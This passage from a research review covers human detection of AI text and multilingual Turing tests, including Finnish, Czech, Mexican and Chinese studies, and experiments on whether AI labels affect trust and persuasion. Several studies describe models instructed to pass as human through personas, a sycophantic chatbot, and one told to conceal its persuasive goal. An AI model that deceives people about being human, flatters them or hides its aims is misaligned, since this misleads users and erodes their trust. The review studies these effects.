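How easily people recognise machine-written text also depends on the model, and larger models are not always harder to spot. One Italian judge was right 88% of the time about text from Anita, a small model adapted to Italian, and 100% of the time about text from the larger GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o's formatting was so consistent.

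Most of the results also rest on one person's judgement. With 600 examples, chance affects a single judge's score by only about four points either way, but this margin doesn't measure how much native speakers differ from one another. Five people judged the Chinese answers and all scored between 99% and 100%, but the task was so easy that they had little room to differ.

### Ordinary readers outside English

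Few studies have tested ordinary readers in other languages, and those studies lag behind the technology. The newest model tested in the studies described below is GPT-4.5, from early 2025.

In January 2025, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, showed 403 members of the Japanese public eight comments on government policy. A person had written one of them, and seven different models had written the others. About 45% of participants thought the human comment was by a human. On average, 43% thought the same of the machine-written ones, so the participants could hardly tell them apart. (The 31.5% that *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* gives for the human comment repeats a slip in the original article, whose own table shows 45.2%. The 31.5% belongs to the comment by Claude 3.5.)

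Participants most often took the comment by OpenAI's o1 for human: 59% did so, compared with 44% for the comment by GPT-4o, an older model. Zaitsu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models deceive people more easily. This is plausible, but each model contributed only one comment, so the difference may be due to the content of those comments.

The texts differed in ways that people could in principle have used to tell them apart. Software that counted function words, word classes and phrase patterns classified 99.8% of a larger set of texts correctly. Participants said they looked at wording, sentence endings, conjunctions and punctuation, and often relied on a feeling that something was unnatural.

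Czech readers did no better with poetry. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, showed 126 native speakers stanzas that were either the original continuation of a published poem or written by GPT-4.5. The readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly but reliably worse than chance, and only 40.2% of the time with contemporary verse. Those who read more poetry or had studied it were no more accurate, although the sample included few professionals.

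Czech makes up less than 1% of typical training data, but Czech readers were only about as accurate at recognising machine-written poems as readers in an English experiment with poems by GPT-3.5, whose accuracy was 46.6%. Marklová and colleagues used the first stanza the model produced each time, without picking the best or correcting anything. Poems that had been selected or edited would probably be harder to recognise.

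Teaching experience seems to help a little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes a 2025 study in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts that resembled German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. This is better than guessing, but lecturers this accurate would still wrongly suspect about one in three students who wrote their own work.

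English readers without special experience are no better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-introductions were written by people or models, with an accuracy of 50% to 52%. Ordinary readers are therefore close to guessing in every language with a sizeable test. But models write all these languages fairly well, so the results may not apply to languages in which models still make obvious mistakes.

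### Whether people can learn it

The most informative study outside English is a Czech experiment on training people to recognise machine-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) recruited 254 native speakers, most of them students or graduates in their twenties. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages in a pair continued the same Czech text, such as a blog post, a piece of fiction or a transcript of speech, but one was by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. The researchers removed formatting, such as asterisks, that could have identified the model's text.

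Participants were randomly assigned either to see the right answer after every pair or to learn their score only at the end. Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. The 65.1% average includes the early mistakes, so accuracy at the end was probably somewhat higher.

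Feedback worked largely by correcting false beliefs. Participants expected machine-written text to be stiff and carefully prepared, like an official document, so they tended to think lively or colloquial passages were written by humans. They also assumed that the more readable passage was the human one, although they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Participants who received feedback relied less on these assumptions.

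Participants who received no feedback were right less than half the time when they were most confident. Milička and colleagues point out that an overconfident teacher might accuse an innocent student. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, so training may help even people who never become good at the task.

Participants who used AI more often did no better in either group. This seems to conflict with the English results for people who use ChatGPT every day. It may be because those experts edited machine-written text and knew where it came from, which gave them the sort of feedback that the Czech experiment provided. People who scroll past unlabelled posts never find out whether they guessed correctly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw more mixed human and AI content online were no better at detection either. If this is right, people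 will not gain the experience that Segersven and Henttonen emphasise just by being exposed to AI text for longer.

Earlier attempts to train English readers raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. They mostly gave people advice or examples beforehand, while the Czech participants received a correction after every pair. Practice with corrections may work better, but the studies also used different texts and models.

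It is also unclear how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to other models or prompts. All the machine-written passages came from GPT-4o with one prompt, so participants may have learned to spot patterns specific to that model. Nobody tested them on another model or weeks later. Models change every few months, so training of this kind would need regular updates.

### Which texts people prefer

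People do not always prefer human writing, even when they can recognise it. Wang and colleagues asked ten people which texts they preferred in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They could choose the human text, a machine-written text from either the original prompt or an improved one, or none of these. They chose the human text in about half the cases.

People could tell human from machine-written Chinese answers and essays almost perfectly, and they generally preferred the human texts. Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets were harder to tell apart, and people preferred a machine-written text at least two thirds of the time. The same pattern appeared within one news task, where a Russian doctoral student who had identified every item correctly preferred the human articles, while two less accurate colleagues preferred the models' articles.

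Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards human writing once they recognise it. But quality could also explain the pattern. The judges found the models' Chinese essays wordy and shallow, which would make them easier to identify and less pleasant to read. For questions about break-ups, depression and other painful subjects, three of four judges preferred the models' answers, partly because some Zhihu users had been unkind.

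The Czech poetry experiment raises the same problem of cause and effect. Readers rated how much they liked each stanza on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4.5's stanzas an average of 2.0 and the poets' 1.4. But stanzas they believed were human averaged 2.3, and those they believed were AI averaged 1.0. They may have marked stanzas down for seeming artificial, or they may have assumed that stanzas they disliked came from a machine. The second explanation would also account for their accuracy being below 50%, since the stanzas they liked were more often GPT-4.5's.

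Experiments that change only the label can show whether people's beliefs about who wrote a text affect how much they like it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one in which the label "AI" affected people's evaluations more than the text did. Beliefs about the author therefore influence liking, though liking may also influence those beliefs.

The preference for machine-written text may also vary between countries. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a study in which journalism students rated news by ChatGPT above news by human journalists, and Spanish students rated it more favourably than Portuguese students did. A propagandist may therefore only need readers not to suspect a machine. If readers do become suspicious, those who cannot tell the difference will also mark down many texts that people wrote.

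## Can a model pass as a person in conversation outside English?

In English conversations, asking questions no longer helps people much in telling a machine from a person, at least when the model is instructed to play a particular kind of person. There is less evidence from other languages, and the best of it is a Finnish test with 36 judges.

### The English baseline

Jones and Bergen first reported their three-party tests in a March 2025 preprint. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with longer conversations.

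The two original experiments used the same game, one with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and the other with 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden person. The judge chatted with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The median conversation had only eight messages, so judges often decided after about four replies from each partner.

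The table shows how often judges mistook the machine for the human. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%. LLaMa-3.1 is an openly available model from Meta, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model used as a baseline alongside ELIZA.

| Machine | Students | Prolific users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% |
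| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% |

With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 with a persona won 56%, close enough to 50% that judges may have been guessing.

Every machine did worse against the students, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. Both groups were English speakers in the United States playing the same game, so a gap of this size between English and another language could easily come from who the judges were. Shared campus life probably explains only part of the difference, because the students were more accurate with all but one of the lines of questioning that people tried. They may just have been better judges, though probably not because of experience with AI, since knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not predict accuracy in either group.

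Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can appear more human than a person because judges compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AI write, and a real person can easily fit their idea of AI better. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. The human partners also had no instructions on how to come across. Jones and Bergen think they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play a shy 19-year-old.

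### What a persona adds

Models without a persona still got a prompt explaining that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, along with recent news and the rules of the game. The persona added a description of who to be and roughly how such a person would write. This raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

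The students could tell the models without a persona from people, but the Prolific users could not do so reliably, since 42% and 47% are not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. The persona therefore mattered most when the judges were good at telling models from people.

Jones and Bergen had tested five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best. The 73% therefore shows what someone can achieve after a little trial and error, rather than what a typical prompt would give. A scammer would presumably run similar tests.

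The choice of model and prompt may also explain why other researchers got a very different result. Segersven and Henttonen note that not every implementation of the test ends in a pass. In one three-party game, which followed Turing's written instructions closely and had no time limit, judges nearly always recognised the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, which is an older model than GPT-4.5. In Jones and Bergen's own game, judges correctly identified GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, as the machine 79% of the time when it had no persona.

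### Do longer conversations expose the machine?

The other obvious difference is the lack of a time limit. Five minutes may be too short to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific users in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

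The drop from 73% to 59% is weak evidence that longer games help judges, because GPT-5 is a different model. LLaMa-3.1 is a fairer comparison because it played games of both lengths. It won 65% of its short games against Prolific users and 56% of its long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra time may help judges a little, but 15 minutes was not enough for them to recognise either model.

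In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) reported a much steeper decline. They had models imitate a real person using that person's chat history, and 236 native speakers then compared the model's chats with the person's. GPT-4 passed in 52% of comparisons after 3 turns, 39% after 10 and 13% after 110, where a turn is roughly a message and its reply.

The last figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. GPT-4 wrote the first 100 of the 110 turns itself, playing both sides, and talked to a real person only for the last ten. By then it was partly imitating its own earlier text, so any bad habit had time to grow. When the two sides took strict turns, messages from Qwen-110B, a Chinese model, ended up about 14 words longer than the real person's, and most judges said that such long messages felt mechanical. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Still, Wu and colleagues identify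 a real weakness of short tests, since a romance scammer has to stay convincing for weeks.

### The Finnish test

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Before collecting the data, they registered a prediction that the model would fail because judges would recognise it more often than chance. They had three reasons to expect this. Finnish training text is scarce, formal Finnish differs from colloquial Finnish, and Finnish judges ought to know what a model's writing looks like because Finland has one of the highest rates of AI adoption in Europe.

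Sixty-six people signed up through Tampere University's database of volunteers, and 36 of them finished a game. Those who signed up were 37 years old on average, and 83% used language models, most of them only weekly or monthly.

Each participant judged one person while answering questions from another. The judge typed a question to both a hidden person and the model, and the two answers appeared on the screen together. After every question, the judge chose which answer was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. They had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, with about five questions on average.

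Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model believable as a person. The model described an ordinary young adult in Finland who chats casually and not too carefully. They used this persona in every game and added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

They wanted to reduce the researchers' influence on the model's performance. If an expert spends days polishing a persona, it is hard to know whether the model or the expert has passed the test. Having the model write the persona also makes tests in different languages easier to compare, because researchers can give it the same request each time. They still had some influence, since they chose the request and added the rule about length. The model might also have written a better or worse persona if asked again.

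According to UC San Diego, Bergen doubted that models can work out for themselves how to seem human. That doubt may be out of date, since ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have managed it quite well. But every Finnish game used the persona, so nobody knows how the model would have done without it.

The prediction was wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of 0.03, where 0 is chance. The judgements after single questions gave a similar ratio of −0.02, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided.

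### The clues that misled Finnish judges

The judges were not guessing at random, although random guessing would explain these totals. Segersven and Henttonen read the reason for each of the 178 judgements and sorted the judgements by what the judge had relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
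| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily experience and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did clearly worse than chance. Half of all participants started with this approach, and 30 of the 36 tried it at least once. Without the 58 judgements based on language, the overall ratio would have been about 0.13 instead of −0.02.

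Participants' biggest mistake was to trust colloquial Finnish. They explicitly named it as a reason in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these judgements were correct, 15 were incorrect and 6 undecided.

One judge asked both partners, a person and a model, what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answer, in relaxed spoken Finnish with a comma missing, was to stress less about what others think. The second was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge thought the person had written the first because of the missing comma and the word *mee*, a colloquial form of "go", but the person had written the second. Content was a better clue than style here, because the model's advice would suit nearly anyone, while the person's was more specific and a little odd.

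This reverses the pattern in older sociological games with human impostors, where language has consistently been the most accurate clue because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model benefited because it could write better than the judges thought it could. The judges knew Finnish well, but their picture of AI was outdated.

A judge who assumed that whoever wrote colloquial Finnish was the machine would have been right at least 15 times out of 23. This would be a poor rule to follow in real life, because the model wrote colloquially to fit its persona, and a different persona would remove the clue.

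English-speaking judges had similar habits. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges most often cited style as the reason for their verdict, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. They were more accurate when they noticed how a partner handled questions, or that a partner didn't know something any AI would know. As in Finnish, targeting known weaknesses of models was associated with better results. English-speaking judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, although few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

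The evidence for the more successful Finnish clues is weaker than for language. The ratio for personal life was only just significant (p = 0.043), and with five kinds of clue tested, one such result could easily be chance. The ratio for known weaknesses was not quite significant (p = 0.059), although a table in the article lists it as significant. The categories are also a bit fuzzy, as the two researchers disagreed on 39% of the reasons when they sorted them separately, before discussing them.

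The table sorts verdicts by what judges relied on, which is not always what they asked about. The question about one's ten-year-old self was personal, but the verdict counts under language because the judge decided based on language. Personal questions helped only slightly, and only when the judge paid attention to the content of the answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that such questions catch machines.

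Judges who looked for signs of a personal life were less confident in their final verdicts, even though such signs were among the better clues. The judges' confidence was as poor a guide to accuracy as that of the Czech readers who received no feedback.

### How strong is the Finnish result?

Segersven and Henttonen counted the test as a pass if the final ratio did not differ significantly from zero. This rule favours the machine when there are few judges, and almost any machine would pass with three, because small experiments rarely detect a difference even if one exists.

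A sample of 36 is better than one of three, but still small. Each final verdict scores 1, 0 or −1, and the standard deviation was 0.97. Dividing this by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 0.16, so the 95% interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody is undecided, a ratio of 0.36 means that judges are right 68% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with judges having a moderate ability to recognise the model, but also with the model fooling them more often than not.

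In the English results, GPT-5's win rate of 59% corresponds to a ratio of about −0.19 on the same scale, and GPT-4.5's 36% without a persona corresponds to about 0.28. Both values lie inside the Finnish interval, although GPT-5 passed and students reliably recognised GPT-4.5 without a persona. The final verdicts do exclude a performance as bad as ELIZA's (0.54) or as good as GPT-4.5's with a persona (−0.46). The researchers would have needed about 360 judges to shrink the margin to 0.10 either way.

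The judgements after single questions give a more precise estimate because each participant made several. The average per participant was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.15. Participants were therefore unlikely to be good at detecting the model, at least from one question at a time. However, nearly a quarter of these judgements were undecided, which pulls the ratio towards zero even if those judges might have been able to identify the model later.

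Jones and Bergen could cite ELIZA, a weak chatbot, as proof that their judges were paying attention. The Finnish game included no such chatbot. The strong effect of colloquial language partly makes up for this, because people clicking at random would not make the same mistake 15 times.

The rule about answer length may also have helped the model, as Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge, though they say its effect is unclear. The rule was reasonable because a model that always writes three times as much as a person would fail for a trivial reason. But outside the laboratory, a bot has no real person's answer to the same question to use as a guide to length. The chats that Wu and colleagues collected suggest that length can be a useful clue, at least with older models.

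Most importantly, no English-speaking group played this game. It differed from Jones and Bergen's in its model, persona, time limit and format, with single questions and answers instead of a continuous chat. ChatGPT 5.2 might have done far better in English under the same rules, or no better. Segersven and Henttonen showed that a model can be hard to tell from a person in Finnish, but not that it is as hard as in English. Their game is publicly available, so a comparison would be fairly easy to run.

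### Fear on the rock face

Segersven and Arminen (2025) report a different outcome in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, in which rock climbers put any questions they liked to a fellow climber and to ChatGPT-4. The model's slang was convincing, but its lack of experiential knowledge, especially of the body, gave it away.

The later tests don't support the idea that machines can't fake bodily experience. The Finnish judges who relied on bodily experience and physical surroundings had a ratio of exactly 0. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. They suspect this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, which gives a model plenty of text to draw on.

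The climbers may have done better because their experience is rarer. Anyone can describe wind, but only a climber knows how it feels to be afraid halfway up a particular kind of route, and another climber will notice if the answer is slightly wrong. If so, impostors are easiest to detect in small groups that share a demanding activity, whatever language the group speaks. This would fit the view that a model passes as a member of a particular community rather than as a human in general.

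The results may instead differ because ChatGPT-4 was a weaker model than ChatGPT 5.2. The climbing test was a pilot study, and only 14 of the Finnish judgements concerned bodily experience, so this evidence is too limited to show which explanation is right. Finding out would require repeating the climbing test with a current model.

Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, describe a similar game among programmers. A judge asked both partners what they do when they are stuck. The model listed sensible steps. The human said that it depends on the problem, and that after looking for information they would ask a colleague who knew about the topic. The judge correctly identified the second answer as the human's, partly because the first read like a list. Giving the model a persona can easily remove that clue, but getting it to say "it depends" as an experienced programmer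 would is probably harder.

### Spanish and Chinese

The few tests in other languages differ too much in design to be ranked against the Finnish one. For *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024) had 102 students at the University of Monterrey in Mexico chat in Spanish with three partners for five minutes each. All three were GPT-4o, playing young women from Monterrey who differed in how friendly they were. The researchers translated one of Jones and Bergen's earlier personas and added local slang, news and a life story.

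The students took the unfriendly character for human 52% of the time, the neutral one 57% and the friendly one 64%. These differences could be due to chance. But when the students had to say which of the three seemed most human, nearly half chose the friendly one.

León-Domínguez and colleagues count any share above 30% as a pass, following a figure in Turing's 1950 paper. This is a low bar, but a more serious problem is that none of the partners was a person, although the students believed that some might be. A student who suspected everybody of being a machine would have been right about all three partners. Without real people for comparison, the results cannot show whether the students could distinguish humans from machines at all.

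Like the Finns, the Mexican students treated slang, swearing and spelling mistakes as signs of a human. One said that a typo felt like a human error. A researcher retyped each of the model's replies by hand before sending it, and may well have introduced the typo.

The English, Finnish and Mexican personas in these tests all describe a young person who writes casually, which suits a chat between strangers and excuses short or vague answers. It is unknown how well a model would pass as someone people expect to write quite differently, such as a Polish pensioner or an Indian tax official.

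Speech is a harder test than text. Judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) heard spoken exchanges in English and Chinese and decided whether the speaker was a person. On average, the eleven systems passed as human 20% of the time in English and 15% in Chinese, and none passed more than 38% of the time in either language.

The Chinese systems look easier to catch partly because judges were more suspicious of everyone in Chinese, including real people. They judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese. Relative to the rate for human speakers, the machines' average rate was about the same in both languages, at 23% in English and 22% in Chinese. Without human speakers for comparison, as in the Mexican test, the results would have shown a language gap that comes mostly from judges being more suspicious in Chinese.

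Pass rates differed between languages far more for individual systems than on average. The system built on Claude Sonnet 4 passed 23% of the time in English and never in Chinese, while the one built on the Chinese model Qwen3 passed 7% of the time in English and 16% in Chinese. A study of only one of these systems would have found a clear difference between the languages, but which language had the higher pass rate would have depended on the system tested.

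## Does seeming human make people trust a model more?

Experiments so far mostly don't support the idea that seeming human gives a chatbot more influence. If it did, a model that passes as a person in Finnish should also be better at persuading Finns. Some of the experiments make a chatbot's manner more humanlike while telling participants that it is a machine. Others keep the text the same and change what people believe about who wrote it.

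### How human one chatbot seems in ten countries

The largest study of humanlike manner, by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, had two parts and 3,500 participants. In the first part, in late summer 2024, 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The language depended on the country, for example Hindi in India, Arabic in Egypt and English in Nigeria. All the participants knew it was a chatbot, and it had been instructed not to claim a body or emotions. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike.

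The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The gap of 0.69 is a little over half of that, so many Americans gave higher ratings than many Indonesians did. Ratings rose with age until the late forties and then fell. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did frequent and infrequent users of AI.

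People mostly talked about how the chatbot conversed when they were asked, in an open question, what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective, 23% its response speed and 18% its authenticity. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious in answer to a survey question about it. The survey questions themselves may therefore have produced some of the high ratings.

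The percentages for the open answers are rough. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human coders only moderately well, though the coders often disagreed with each other too. The counts also combine praise and complaints, so someone who found the replies too slow counts the same as someone who was impressed by their speed.

### What the two groups of countries can show

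Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether ratings were higher in countries whose culture differs more from that of the United States, as measured by an index of cultural distance. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries it was not significant (p = 0.127). The 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the true relation could be strong or absent.

The grouping also calls for some caution because it is based on the ratings themselves. Splitting ten countries at a wide gap in their average ratings will produce two groups that differ. With 100 people per country, each average has a margin of error of about 0.24 points, so a country near the dividing line might switch groups in a new sample.

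Language alone can't explain the pattern, since English speakers appear in both groups. The quality of the model's writing probably doesn't explain it either. German and Japanese speakers rated the chatbot as less human than Arabic speakers did, even though models have much more German and Japanese text to learn from and so should write those languages better. Expectations could still play a part, because someone who expects poor Arabic from a chatbot may be especially impressed by fluent replies.

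The remaining explanations are culture, expectations and habits in using rating scales, and the study can't separate them. Asking participants to also rate a chat with a real person and one with a crude chatbot such as ELIZA would have helped. If Indonesians rated all three chats higher than Germans did, we could learn little about AI from the gap.

### Making the chatbot more humanlike

The second part was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It varied two features of the chatbot independently, making four versions, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

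One factor was presentation. The humanlike one had a local first name, a picture of a person, casual wording with emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like one had a picture of a robot and answered quickly in a neutral, uniform way. The other factor was sociability. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

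The table shows how much each version raised the human-likeness rating on the five-point scale, compared with the least humanlike one.

| | Factual | Sociable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like presentation | baseline | +0.181 |
| Humanlike presentation | +0.204 | +0.386 |

The effects of the two changes simply add together. Combined, they moved the rating by only a little more than half the gap between the two groups of countries. They did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent.

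The effect of the most humanlike version on ratings was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go too far when they write in their summary that the humanlike design reliably raised ratings in all the countries. Indians and Egyptians had given high ratings in the first part, which may have left less room for an increase, but Brazilians had also given high ratings.

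People who talked to the most humanlike version did engage more, sending a quarter of a standard deviation more messages than those who talked to the least humanlike one. The chatbot also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and each side's messages may have prompted more from the other.

Trust did not rise. Participants said how much they trusted the AI, and then played a game for real money:

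1. The participant receives 100 points, which are worth a cash bonus.
2. They send any number of these points to the AI and keep the rest.
3. The researchers triple the points sent.
4. The AI decides how many of the tripled points to return.

Someone who starts with 100 points, sends 50 and gets 75 back ends up with 125, but if they get nothing back, they are left with 50. The number of points sent therefore measures trust when people have points to lose. That number was practically the same for the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise significantly overall either.

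However, the game measures only one kind of trust. Participants knew that the AI would try to maximise its own points, so they had to decide whether it would share. A person could sensibly keep all their points and still believe the chatbot's claims about vaccines.

Results in Brazil and Japan differed from the overall result. In Brazil, humanlike design increased engagement, stated trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the feeling that it could be a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but no added warmth lowered stated trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the feeling that it could be a friend.

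The country results are tentative. With six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons with the baseline, there were 108 tests, and about five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect fairly large effects but not small ones. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the results exploratory for this reason.

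They suggest that Japanese people are used to humanlike machines and so notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic. But the language could also be the cause. Casual Japanese can sound rude from a stranger, and the version people disliked was casual without being warm. An experiment that varied only how polite the language was could test this.

### Humanlike manner and human identity in a debate

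The chats in the ten-country study were about food, and nobody was trying to change anyone's mind. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested human-likeness in an argument. In this study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and GPT-4o then argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and the others that it was "an expert". Separately, they had the model write in either its usual tone or a more human one.

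Neither change made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. In another experiment, slowing an AI down made it seem more human but less persuasive.

The "expert" label only weakly disguised the AI. Boissin and colleagues never said outright that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, only 45% of the group given this label clearly wrote as if they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Belief change was similar in these two subgroups, so the weak disguise is less likely to have hidden an effect of seeming human.

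*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew they were debating an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, which the researchers made more believable with a backstory and artificial delays. A control group chatted about the fire service.

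Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 points with the human label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to find a machine less threatening and more neutral. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral.

The main weakness is that Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been about 9 points, not much more than the 7 points under the AI label. If they had changed as much as the people who knew their partner was an AI, the average would have been about 11. The human label probably did increase persuasion in this experiment, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

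Ballot and colleagues think that people are more careful about sources when the topic is health, and that attitudes to AI have become more negative since the earlier experiment. Other health research fits the first idea. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which labelling corrections of health myths "AI-written" made them less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

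### Labels on AI-written text

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. If a model's influence depended on people mistaking it for a person, this rule should reduce that influence.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The argument was attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. Support for the policy moved by 9.7 points on average. It moved about one point less with the AI label than with the human label. That difference could be chance, and the 95% interval makes a penalty of more than 3 points unlikely. The difference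 between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points.

The policies were obscure and not very divisive, and both labels described the author as an expert, so a plain "written by AI" label might do worse. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier research often found that people responded less favorably to a source labeled as AI. Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. In another experiment they describe, people thought an adviser less competent when it was labeled as AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

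*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in conversations. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw the warning felt about as sure that they were in the right, and were about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. Trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of its influence, so the trust results from the ten countries are only limited evidence about persuasion.

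Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in the week before Article 50 took effect. A chatbot argued for one side of a policy issue with 1,500 British adults, who saw one of three things:

| What participants saw | Change in attitude |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The AI label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 points |

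This experiment had no active control, so the changes may include some drift unrelated to the arguments, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the rows.

The AI label had no effect because 98% to 99% of participants in every group already thought they were talking to an AI. Participants did learn from the chatbot's instructions which side it would argue for, how it would do so and that it was supposed to hide its goal. Learning this roughly halved the chatbot's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of these details mattered most, and people might get used to such notices if they saw them every day.

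It is unclear why this disclosure worked when the warning about flattery did not. One possible reason is that the campaign's chatbot pushed people towards a position that was not their own, while the flattering chatbot told them what they wanted to hear.

### An American or a Chinese model

People might care less about whether a source is a machine than about who made it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this in April 2026 with 403 American adults. Each participant debated in English with a chatbot that was presented as either DiscoveryAI, a new product from an American company, or ZhengheAI, a new product from a Chinese one. Both were actually GPT-4o and argued against the participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

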